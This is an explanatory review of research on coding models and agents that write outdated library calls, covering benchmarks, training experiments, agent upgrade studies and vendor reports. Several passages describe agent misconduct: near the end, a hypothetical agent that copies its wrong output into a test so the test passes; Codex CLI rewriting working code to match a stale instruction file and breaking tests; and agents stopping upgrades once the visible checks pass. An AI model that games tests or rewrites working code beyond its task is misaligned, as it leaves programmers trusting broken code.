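| Changed signature | 185 | 58.2% |
| Deprecated function | 24 | 40.4% |
| Changed behavior, same signature | 195 | 38.0% |

Functions that look the same but behave differently were the hardest case here, much as modified functions were in Python. Old code still compiles, and the only sign of the change is a sentence in the documentation. Familiar forms should be most persistent in this case, but these tasks also require the most careful reading, and the researchers did not sort the wrong answers by cause. The figure for deprecated functions is uncertain because it rests on 24 tasks, and individual models solved between 21% and 75% of them.

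For five of the models, Liang and colleagues compared 204 tasks based on changes from July to October 2023 with 220 tasks based on changes made after all the models' cutoffs:

| Changes | Without information | With information | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the cutoff | 56.1% | 70.9% | 14.8 |
| After the cutoff | 32.5% | 41.4% | 8.9 |

Information about the functions helped less when the models had never seen them, which suggests that missing knowledge was not the only problem. The researchers suggest that some prior knowledge of a function makes it easier to use the documentation. That would also explain why the models in the Python study did so well with replacements they already knew. But the two sets contain different functions, and the newer tasks may be harder.

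In one example from the study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was asked for the first few elements of a Rust array slice and wrote an older pattern that bypasses Rust's memory-safety checks. When the researchers told it about `first_chunk_mut`, a safer function for the purpose, the model used it correctly. The function became stable in March 2024 and the model's cutoff was April 2024, so the model may hardly have seen it. The researchers, however, describe the function as stable "well before" the cutoff and present the first answer as a habit that persisted anyway.

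Liang and colleagues also let a search system find the information, which raised the average for functions released after the cutoff from 34.9% to 48.4%. They say that supplying the right information directly would have given 57.7%, but that figure comes from the models' scores on all 588 tasks, including those about older changes. For the three models with a separate result for changes after the cutoff, direct information gave 41% to 46%, and retrieval gave 43% to 49%. The study therefore does not show that retrieval was the weak point. In GitChameleon 2.0, even the best result with retrieved documents left about 40% of the problems unsolved.

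### Invented changes

With real library changes, researchers can never be sure what a model saw in training. Liu, Pandit and colleagues (2024), in *CodeUpdateArena*, avoided this by having GPT-4 invent 161 changes to 54 Python functions, along with 670 problems that call for them. One change gives `numpy.argsort`, which returns the order that would sort an array, a new `reverse` argument. A program could then get the descending order with

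`np.argsort(x, reverse=True)`

where a programmer today might write `np.argsort(x)[::-1]`. Both work in the altered library, but only the first uses the change.

To tell them apart, the researchers ran each program twice. A program counted as using the change only if it passed all the tests with the altered function and failed some of them with the original. They also recorded how many programs passed with the altered function, whichever way they were written. The results below are for first attempts:

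| Model | Used the change, no documentation | Used the change, with documentation | Solved either way, with documentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.9% | 58.7% | 68.4% |
| GPT-4 | 2.7% | 34.1% | 63.9% |
| DeepSeek-Coder v1.5 (7B) | 3.2% | 11.8% | 50.9% |
| DeepSeek-Coder v1 (6.7B) | 2.9% | 10.3% | 35.1% |
| CodeLlama (7B) | 4.4% | 6.7% | 32.0% |

The difference between the last two columns is the share of programs that worked without depending on the change. It is 30 points for GPT-4, nearly half of its correct solutions, and 10 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, about a seventh. For the three small models, it is more than two thirds of their correct solutions.

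The prompts asked the models to use the updated function, so these programs are the most frequent sign in this group of studies that models keep to familiar code after being given a new interface. They would be easy to miss because they give the right answers. Some may have used the change properly in a problem whose tests did not depend on it, so the true share that kept to familiar code is probably lower. Using a familiar method may also be sensible when it is more likely to work than an attempt to use the new argument.

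Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4 each solved about two thirds of the problems, so their general programming ability was similar on this test. But Claude used what the prompt had just introduced much more often.

### Training the change into the model

Documentation in the prompt takes up space every time the model is used, and somebody has to find the right page. The alternative is to train the model further so that the new interface is stored in its weights.

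Liu, Pandit and colleagues trained their three small models on one change at a time. Training on the documentation text did almost nothing. DeepSeek-Coder v1.5, for example, went from 3.2% to 3.6%. Training on solved problems that use the change raised the three models to between 23% and 29%, well above their results with documentation in the prompt.

The improvement came with lower scores on the HumanEval exercises for two models. DeepSeek-Coder v1.5 fell from 67.1% to 37.3% and CodeLlama from 39.8% to 17.0%, while DeepSeek-Coder v1 did not decline. On a smaller set of problems, DeepSeek-Coder v1.5 reached 9.6% when trained only on problems about unrelated changes, compared with 34.8% when the training included the right change. Most of the benefit therefore came from learning the particular change, not from practice with the format.

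This does not show that training works better than prompting. The trained models had seen worked examples, whereas the prompts contained only documentation. Liu, Peng and colleagues found that examples in a prompt help much more than a signature does, so a fair comparison would put the same examples in the prompt.

#### Real changes and preference training

In *CODESYNC*, Wang, Chu and colleagues (2025) used real changes to 220 functions from six Python libraries. For each function, they took 15 pieces of public code that call it and had the model DeepSeek-V3 write an old and a new version of each call. They used ten of each function's pairs for training and five for testing. In the tests, a model must complete the arguments of a call, correct an old call, or choose the right call from four, all without being given documentation.

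Before any training, nine larger models did poorly. GPT-4o chose the right call in 39.0% of cases and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 36.1%, compared with 25% for guessing. Their scores for completing a call were below 20 out of 100 on BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference text. Like exact match, BLEU penalises some correct calls.

The researchers then trained five models of about 7 billion parameters with five methods. Two of the methods were forms of supervised fine-tuning, which shows the model only the new call. The other three, including direct preference optimisation, show the model both calls and train it to prefer the new one. If habit were the main obstacle, training against the old call should help more than training on the new one alone.

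Whether preference training beat ordinary fine-tuning depended on the model. For Qwen2.5-7B, the completion score rose from 8.0 to 18.3 with ordinary fine-tuning and to about 25 with each preference method. For CodeLlama-7B, ordinary fine-tuning did best, scoring 31.6 compared with 24 to 28 for the preference methods. Preference training was clearly better for one of the remaining three models and made little consistent difference for the other two.

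Better completion scores did not always mean that a model could recognise the right call. Qwen2.5-7B's completion score tripled, but its multiple-choice score rose only from 28.5% to between 33% and 34%. DeepSeek-Coder's multiple-choice score fell from 31% to between 6% and 8% because the trained model stopped following the answer format. The trained models may partly have learned how DeepSeek-V3 writes calls, since it wrote both the training examples and the reference answers. Wang, Chu and colleagues did not run the completed programs, so the share of working calls is unknown.

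#### Training models to use documentation

A different approach leaves the facts in the prompt and trains the model to use them. Liu, Peng and colleagues fine-tuned a model on some functions and tested it on others. Its results improved substantially when the prompt contained information about the new function and hardly at all when it did not. *ReCode* (2025) trains models with reinforcement learning on about 2,000 examples of moving code between versions with the help of update notes. After this training, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B did better on CodeUpdateArena's invented changes than a 32-billion-parameter model from the same family.

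The training examples did not contain the functions in these tests, so the models must have improved at applying what the prompt supplied. Some of the original failures therefore came from poor use of available information. The results do not show whether the models became less likely to fall back on familiar code or better at using documentation.

### Newer models

Most of the models in these experiments are small, and even the larger ones date from 2025 or earlier. Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment of Ashik and colleagues with models released in 2026. Cipollone and colleagues tested models from that year, but the descriptions in their prompts left out the function's signature. *Beyond Repository Boundaries* (2026) introduces a benchmark that could be used to repeat Ashik and colleagues' experiment, with tasks that run under both an old and a new set of library versions. The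 paper used GPT-5.4 without documentation to check that the tasks were sensitive to the version.

The closest evidence comes from companies that tested documentation for their own products. Google warns on its developer pages that coding agents often suggest an outdated package for its Gemini models, which it attributes to the age of the agents' training data. Google's *Closing the knowledge gap with agent skills* describes a "skill", a set of instructions that an agent can load, with current information about the package. The Decoder's *Google's new Gemini API Agent Skill patches the knowledge gap* reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview solved 28.2% of 117 tasks without the skill and 96.6% with it. Older Gemini models gained much less.

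Those percentages correspond to 33 and 113 tasks, so only four failures remained. If the result is sound, the model's tendency to write old calls was no serious obstacle once it had the right information, whereas in the Python study only 58% of answers worked. But Google chose the tasks and wrote the instructions, possibly with such tasks in mind. The test also covers a single package, and the reported scores do not separate old calls from other mistakes.

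A test by Vercel, the company behind the web framework Next.js, suggests that access to documentation can matter more than whether a model follows it. *AGENTS.md outperforms skills in our agent evals* reports that coding agents passed every test of new Next.js functions when their prompt always included an index of the documentation. When the agents had to load the documentation as a skill, they passed at most 79% of the tests, even when told to use the skill. Without those instructions, they did no better than agents with no documentation.

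## Coding agents in real projects

A *coding agent* is a program that lets a language model work on a software project by opening files, running commands, searching the web and using the results to choose the next step. In most of the experiments described so far, the model had only the prompt and its parametric knowledge. An agent, however, can check what the project requires. Many projects have a *lock file*, which records the exact version of each installed library, and the source code of those libraries is usually on the same machine. Before writing a least-squares call, an agent could open the installed copy of PyTorch and see that `torch.lstsq` no longer works.

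The agent could also skip these steps, write `torch.lstsq(B, A)` from habit and run the program. It can then copy the replacement from the error message and continue, without the programmer ever learning that the first attempt was wrong. This only works for mistakes that produce an error message, and even agents that could run code failed many of the problems in GitChameleon 2.0.

### Loud and silent failures

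A *loud failure* stops the build, the program or a test and leaves an error message. Calls to removed functions nearly always fail loudly, and calls with a removed parameter usually do.

A forum post about the code editor Cursor, *Ever had Cursor confidently write a deprecated API?*, gives a rough idea of how often a fairly recent model makes such mistakes in a first draft. Its author built SDKProof, a tool that compiles each of a model's answers against the installed library, and used it to test Claude Opus 4.8 on about 15 tasks for each of three TypeScript libraries with new major versions. The model scored 80 out of 100 for Prisma 7 and 90 for both Zod 4 and version 7 of Vercel's AI SDK. The errors the author lists all use forms from the previous version, such as `parameters` where the AI SDK now uses `inputSchema`.

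This is a small practitioner test. With about 15 tasks per library, a score of 90 means one or two failures, and the difference between 80 and 90 could easily be chance. The author also concludes that a model does worse the more recently a library has changed, but three scores can't establish that. The more useful point for agents is that an agent that compiled its code would have received an error message for every one of these failures. But code with the right names and the wrong behaviour would have passed the test, because the tool never ran the programs.

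Deprecated functions that still work, such as `np.alltrue` in NumPy 1.25.0, give an agent much less evidence that it chose the wrong call. An agent that sees the right result and no warning has no reason to change the call. The call fails later, when the project moves to a version without the function.

A changed default value can do damage immediately. Suppose a function for averaging a column counts empty cells as zeros in version 2 of a library but skips them from version 3. For a column containing 4, an empty cell and 8, the same call returns 4 in version 2 and 6 in version 3. A model that learned version 2 would probably not set an option for empty cells, because the default there already counts them as zeros. Its program still runs in version 3 and passes a test whose column has no empty cells.

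Code that breaks a project's conventions often raises no error either. If a project uses Python's `logging` module and an agent uses `print` instead, the messages still appear on the screen, but they may be missing from the log that somebody searches after a fault.

#### An illustration with 20 calls

The following numbers are invented. Suppose that an agent writes a program with 20 calls whose correct form depends on the library version. It gets each call right 97% of the time, and the errors are independent. The chance that all 20 are right is

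0.97²⁰ ≈ 54%

Now suppose that the agent runs its code, that four fifths of the errors are loud, and that it repairs all of these. Each call is then wrong 0.6% of the time instead of 3%, and the chance that all 20 are right becomes

0.994²⁰ ≈ 89%

In the remaining 11% of programs, every error is silent. The table divides the programs by what the programmer would see (the first row falls short of 100% because of rounding):

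| | Correct | Stops with an error | Runs but is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without feedback | 54% | 38% | 7% |
| With feedback | 89% | 0% | 11% |

Feedback is clearly useful because it makes most of the crashing programs correct. But it also raises the share of all programs that run but are wrong from 7% to 11%. Some of the programs that used to crash also contained a silent error, and the crash gave the programmer a reason to look at the code. About one in nine of the programs that run is wrong with or without feedback, so a program that runs is no more trustworthy than before.

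The result depends heavily on how many errors are loud. If only half were, 74% of programs would be correct after repair instead of 89%. It is also unrealistic to assume that errors are independent. A model that has learned the old name of a parameter will probably write it in every call to that function. At the same error rate, more programs would then be entirely correct, and the faulty ones would contain several errors each.

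### Library upgrades with hidden breakage

Upgrading a library is a good test of what agents miss, because the project's code and tests were written for the old version. In *Update from Hell*, Luo, He and colleagues (2026) built DEPBENCH, a benchmark of such upgrades. They started with 4,660 *pull requests* (proposed changes to a project) that upgrade bots had opened on GitHub and people had then added to. In one, a bot moved a project from version 8.1.0 to 10.3.3 of `glob`, a library that finds files by name pattern. A programmer then had to replace `glob.sync(path)` with `globSync(path)` in the code and tests.

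The researchers split each pull request into the version change, the programmer's repair of the code and the changes to the tests. They kept it only if the project behaved as follows:

| State of the project | Required result |
|---|---|
| Old version, untouched | Pass |
| New version, new tests, no repair | Fail |
| New version, new tests, repair | Pass |
| Old version, new tests, repair | Fail |

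The last condition excludes cases in which the new tests are unrelated to the upgrade. After a further review by people and a language model, 203 tasks remained: 68 from JavaScript and TypeScript projects, 65 from Java, 40 from Go, 20 from Rust and 10 from Python.

Each agent had 30 minutes to upgrade the library in the old project. It could download packages and read documentation online, but could not open the project's repository or the original pull request. It also could not see the programmer's repair or the new tests while it worked.

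Luo and colleagues tested ten combinations of agent and model. The last three columns count the tasks in which the agent consulted documentation or release notes, looked at the library's own code, and ran tests:

| Agent and model | Tasks passed, of 203 | Documentation | Library code | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 104 | 75 | 169 | 197 |
| Copilot CLI, GPT-5.5 | 99 | 20 | 141 | 186 |
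| Copilot CLI, Claude Opus 4.8 | 83 | 20 | 169 | 186 |
| OpenCode, GPT-5.5 | 80 | 54 | 144 | 170 |
| OpenCode, Claude Opus 4.8 | 80 | 44 | 161 | 185 |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.8 | 79 | 77 | 172 | 193 |
| Claude Code, GPT-5.5 | 71 | 36 | 170 | 197 |
| Claude Code, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 53 | 110 | 116 | 197 |
| Copilot CLI, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 52 | 62 | 80 | 150 |
| OpenCode, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 51 | 43 | 68 | 115 |

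The best combination of model and agent program passed 51% of the tasks. GPT-5.5 passed between 71 and 104 tasks, depending on which of four agent programs it ran in. The model's knowledge from training was the same in all four, so most of the difference probably comes from how each program prompts the model, which tools it offers and how it applies changes.

Agents that consulted the documentation more often did not pass more tasks. Gemini 3.5 Flash in Claude Code consulted it most often and passed 53 tasks, while GPT-5.5 in Copilot CLI hardly used it and passed 99. The models differ in ability, and a weaker one may need to look things up more, so this doesn't show that documentation is useless. The stronger models read the library's own code more often and may have learned enough from it.

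Agents generally did best on Java. Codex with GPT-5.5, for example, passed 46 of 65 Java tasks, 27 of 68 JavaScript and TypeScript tasks, and 6 of 20 Rust tasks. Luo and colleagues suggest that Java's type checks and standard build tools guide the repair. But Rust's compiler is also very strict, and most combinations of agent and model passed only two Rust tasks, so strict checking cannot fully explain the Java results.

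#### What the visible tests did not reveal

For four of the combinations, the researchers examined 521 failed runs, some of which they later repeated. In 322 of the 521 runs (62%), the tests or build that the agent could see had passed before the hidden tests failed. An agent that stops when the visible checks pass would have treated these upgrades as finished.

One such upgrade was in ArcadeDB, a database that uses the query language Gremlin. In Gremlin 3.7.4, a query could add one to the largest number that fits in a 64-bit integer and get a result. Version 3.8.0 raises an overflow error instead. ArcadeDB's old test checked for a result, and the new one checks for the error. The query is the same in both tests, so an agent cannot find the change by looking for renamed functions. At least four of the ten combinations passed this task.

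Another case, which Luo and colleagues present as a typical incomplete repair, is less convincing. A library for the code-hosting service GitLab changed its identification numbers from Go's `int` type to `int64`. Copilot CLI with GPT-5.5 detected the change but left one function returning a list of `int`, which failed the hidden test. The library's migration guide, which Luo and colleagues quote, lets projects either adopt `int64` or convert the numbers back to `int`, so the agent's solution may have been valid but different from the programmer's. If other hidden tests are as strict, the scores understate how many upgrades would have worked. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that the scores could also be too high, because code can pass a project's tests and still be wrong.

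#### Old code left in place

Of the 99 tasks that Codex with GPT-5.5 failed, the researchers classed 30 as incomplete migrations, 24 as wrong results, 13 as compilation or naming errors, and 11 as upgrades the agent never attempted. Their classification has no category for cases where the agent wrote an older API because it was more familiar.

An incomplete migration can look just like a default-form error, because both leave an old call where the project needs a new one. The cause is different if the old call was already in the project and the agent failed to replace it. The agents usually recognized that something had changed. In 192 of its 203 runs, Codex with GPT-5.5 stated what it thought the upgrade had broken. DEPBENCH is therefore good evidence that agents leave upgrades unfinished when the visible tests pass, but weak evidence about agents' tendency to use familiar APIs.

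### Libraries in agents' pull requests

Benchmarks use tasks that researchers chose for a known difficulty. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist, 2025) looked at what agents do in ordinary work. The sample contains 26,760 pull requests by five agents (Claude Code, Cursor, Devin, Copilot and Codex) in 1,832 public GitHub projects with more than 100 stars.

The agents' code imported at least one library in 29.5% of the pull requests, but only 1.3% added a library that the project did not already list:

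| Language | Pull requests | Adding a library | Libraries added | With a version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TypeScript and JavaScript | 7,480 | 9 | 95 | 100% |
| Python | 7,190 | 200 | 1,237 | 82.5% |
| Go | 10,107 | 16 | 203 | 100% |
| C# | 1,983 | 120 | 593 | 46.9% |
| All | 26,760 | 345 | 2,128 | 75.0% |

Twist compares the 75% with earlier research in which only about 9% of library-related exchanges with language models mentioned a version, and concludes that agents handle versions better. It concedes that the two figures are not directly comparable, because people often discuss a library without needing to mention its version. File formats also explain part of the result. Go's dependency file requires a version for every library, so the agents deserve no credit for the 100% there. C# projects can keep version numbers in a central file that the study did not read, so the 46.9% may be too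 low.

The 2,128 libraries came from only 345 pull requests, a few of which set up whole new projects, so the 75% describes the start of a project more than routine maintenance. Stating a version also doesn't make it a good one, since many of the versions models chose in the PinTrace experiment had known vulnerabilities. KTH, the technical university in Stockholm, offers a small program for Claude Code that catches outdated version numbers. When the agent writes an exact version into a dependency file, the program checks it against the official package registry and blocks the change if a newer release exists. The agent then sees the current version and tries again.

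In nearly 99% of the pull requests, the agents worked with libraries that the project already had. Their main task was to write calls that suit the installed versions. Twist did not examine whether they did, and it leaves the question of whether agents' pull requests rely on deprecated features to later research. Its large sample of real work therefore provides no estimate of how often agents write an outdated form of a call.

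### House rules and instruction files

Projects also have *house rules*, their own conventions for things like logging messages, handling errors or naming files. A model cannot have learned these from public code in general. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025), a study of agents' pull requests, describes persistent friction between what agents write and what teams expect, and attributes it to training on many projects with conflicting conventions.

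Many teams therefore write their rules down for agents, usually in a file called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. The agent adds this file to its prompt at the start of a session and keeps it there (*Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files*, 2026). *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026) reports that researchers disagree about whether such files help agents complete their tasks. Experiments on whether agents follow the rules in these files have also produced quite different results.

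#### A comment in every function

McMillan (2026), in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, gave Claude Code an unambiguous rule to begin every new or changed function with the comment `// @tracked`. Without the instruction file, the agent never wrote this comment in 1,669 functions. With the file, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote it in 60% to 68% of functions. Changing the file's length or arrangement made no detectable difference, nor did adding a second file with a contradictory rule.

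The task mattered more, with the agent following the rule in 71% of functions when it built a new page and 45% when it reorganised existing code. Compliance also tended to fall unevenly as a session went on, but McMillan noticed this pattern only while analysing the data.

The rule was in the prompt and the agent followed it in other functions, so missing knowledge cannot explain these omissions. The agent left out a small extra step rather than replacing the specified form with a more familiar one, which is closer to forgetting than to writing `torch.lstsq` from habit.

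#### Rules that go against a default

*Harness-IF* (Huang, Que and colleagues, 2026) tested more varied rules. The researchers placed 25 to 35 rules in each of 60 coding tasks, in project files, system prompts, tool descriptions and users' requests. An agent that follows a rule might have done the same thing without it, so they labelled the rules that oppose models' default behaviour. They identified these rules partly by running the tasks without the rule and partly by their own judgement.

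All 12 models followed the rules that oppose a default less often than they followed the rules overall. Claude Opus 4.7, the best of them, followed 85.9% of all rules and 78.6% of the opposing ones. The average difference was 5.8 points, but this understates the gap because the overall figure includes the opposing rules. They account for 52% of the verdicts, so the gap between them and the remaining rules is roughly 5.8 / 0.48, or 12 points.

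This is some of the best evidence that defaults still affect agents when the prompt contains the specified form, but it has weaknesses. Rules that oppose a default may also be harder to carry out, and another language model, GPT-5.2, took part in about 87% of the verdicts. The rules cover workflow and output format as well as code, so the 12 points do not measure how often agents write an old API.

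#### An outdated instruction file

In *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) found much stronger compliance. They built 40 small Python projects in which the instruction file contradicted the existing code. For example, the file might ask for `print` while every module used logging, or the other way round. Each of the 16 kinds of convention appeared in both directions, so an agent that always preferred one option could not score well on both. Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Codex CLI with GPT-6 Sol then added a feature to each project.

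The agents followed the file in 90.1% of their choices and the existing code in 4.2%. Claude Code mentioned the conflict in 79 of its 80 runs but still mostly followed the file. Codex CLI rewrote working code to match the file in 20 of its 80 runs, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those 20.

When the researchers added a sentence to the user's own instructions that gave existing code priority over documentation, the agents followed the code in 91.4% of choices, the rewrites stopped and all tests passed. Xu and Wu attribute the original behaviour to the way models rank their inputs. In their explanation, the file arrives as an instruction and the code as tool output, which models learn to treat as less authoritative.

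These agents do seem to respond to project rules. Their models are newer than McMillan's, which may account for some of the difference. The rules also differ. An agent writing a feature that reports its progress has to choose between `print` and logging, and the file specifies which to use. McMillan's rule requires an extra comment, which the agent can omit by mistake. The projects in Xu and Wu's experiment were also small, with four or five choices per task, whereas McMillan's longer tasks involved about 16 functions each.

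The experiment adds another possible cause of old forms in an agent's work, since the agent may have copied them from an instruction file that nobody updated. The agent may also never have received the rule. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), Claude Code by default reads AGENTS.md only if it finds no CLAUDE.md file. If a programmer adds a private file named CLAUDE.local.md to a project that relies on AGENTS.md, the agent stops reading the shared rules and gives no warning.

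None of these experiments used a company's internal library. An agent has to learn such a library from the project itself, and it could easily write calls to a popular public library with a similar purpose instead. How often this happens is unknown.

### Microsoft's account of an ignored tool

The clearest report of an agent going against an explicit request is Microsoft's *Why AI coding agents keep using deprecated CLIs and SDKs* (2026). It concerns the SharePoint Framework, which Microsoft maintains and programmers use to extend its SharePoint platform. For years, programmers had started new projects with a Yeoman-based generator, using the command `yo @microsoft/sharepoint`. Microsoft was preparing to replace the generator with a new command-line tool, the SPFx CLI, and tested whether agents would use the new tool.

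When Microsoft asked an agent to set up a project, the agent wrote the old command from memory. It did the same when explicitly told to use the new tool, because it interpreted the request as an imprecise reference to the old generator. In a similar evaluation, the model considered whether a separate new tool might exist, found too little evidence to confirm it, and chose the established one.

Microsoft blames ten years of tutorials and forum answers about the old tool. The new tool's name, "SPFx CLI", made things worse because it sounds like a description of any command-line tool for the framework. These details suggest that the agent did not know the new tool, which Microsoft had not yet released widely, and took its name to mean the old one. If so, the error came from missing knowledge and an ambiguous instruction rather than from overriding.

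The account is useful because it shows an agent that could have searched the documentation but was confident enough not to. If the old generator still worked, no error message would have revealed the mistake.

Microsoft recommends giving agents the exact new command and explicitly banning the old one, and claims that models follow "do not use" more reliably than a positive instruction alone. Microsoft is reporting as a maintainer and doesn't name the model or give the number of runs or any success rates, so the report shows that the problem occurred but not how common it is or how well the remedies work. Microsoft also mentions a related problem that comes from the tools themselves, in which the package manager npm silently gives an agent an old package version even though the model can identify the right one.

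### Whether tools solve the problem or hide it

Agents can often fix failures that produce clear error messages, which supports the view that tools largely solve the problem. All the errors in the SDKProof test would have appeared when the agent compiled its code, and many error messages name the replacement. Companies also build these checks into their process. Anthropic's *Spotify cuts migration time by 90% with Claude Agent SDK* describes an agent that formats the code, checks its style, builds it and runs the tests before submitting a pull request. This is a promotional page from the company that sells the software, and time saved doesn't measure how many errors remained. But it plausibly explains how agents can do a great deal of useful migration work despite outdated knowledge.

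The opposing view is that tools remove the visible errors and leave the ones nobody notices. The DEPBENCH runs support this view, since most of the failed upgrades researchers examined had passed the visible checks. Tools remove the crashes that might have made a programmer suspicious, as in the 20-call illustration, but they do not create the silent errors. Losing those crashes does harm mainly when people treat a passing run as proof that the code is correct. The optimistic view seems right for removed functions, but the evidence favours the pessimistic one for changed behaviour and unwritten conventions.

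A team can also move errors from one group to the other. Running Python with `-W error` turns deprecation warnings into errors, so a call to `np.alltrue` stops the program and the agent has to deal with it. A *linter*, which checks code against fixed rules, can reject `print` in a project that uses logging. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* suggests connecting agents to linters for this reason. A short script could also catch McMillan's missing comments by checking the first line of every function.

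Changed results are harder to catch, because somebody has to know the right answer. Suppose that, in the earlier example of the column with an empty cell, the project needs empty cells to count as zeros. A test that expects 4 would fail under version 3, and the agent could correct the call. But if the agent runs its program and copies the output, 6, into the test as the expected result, the test passes and the error stays.
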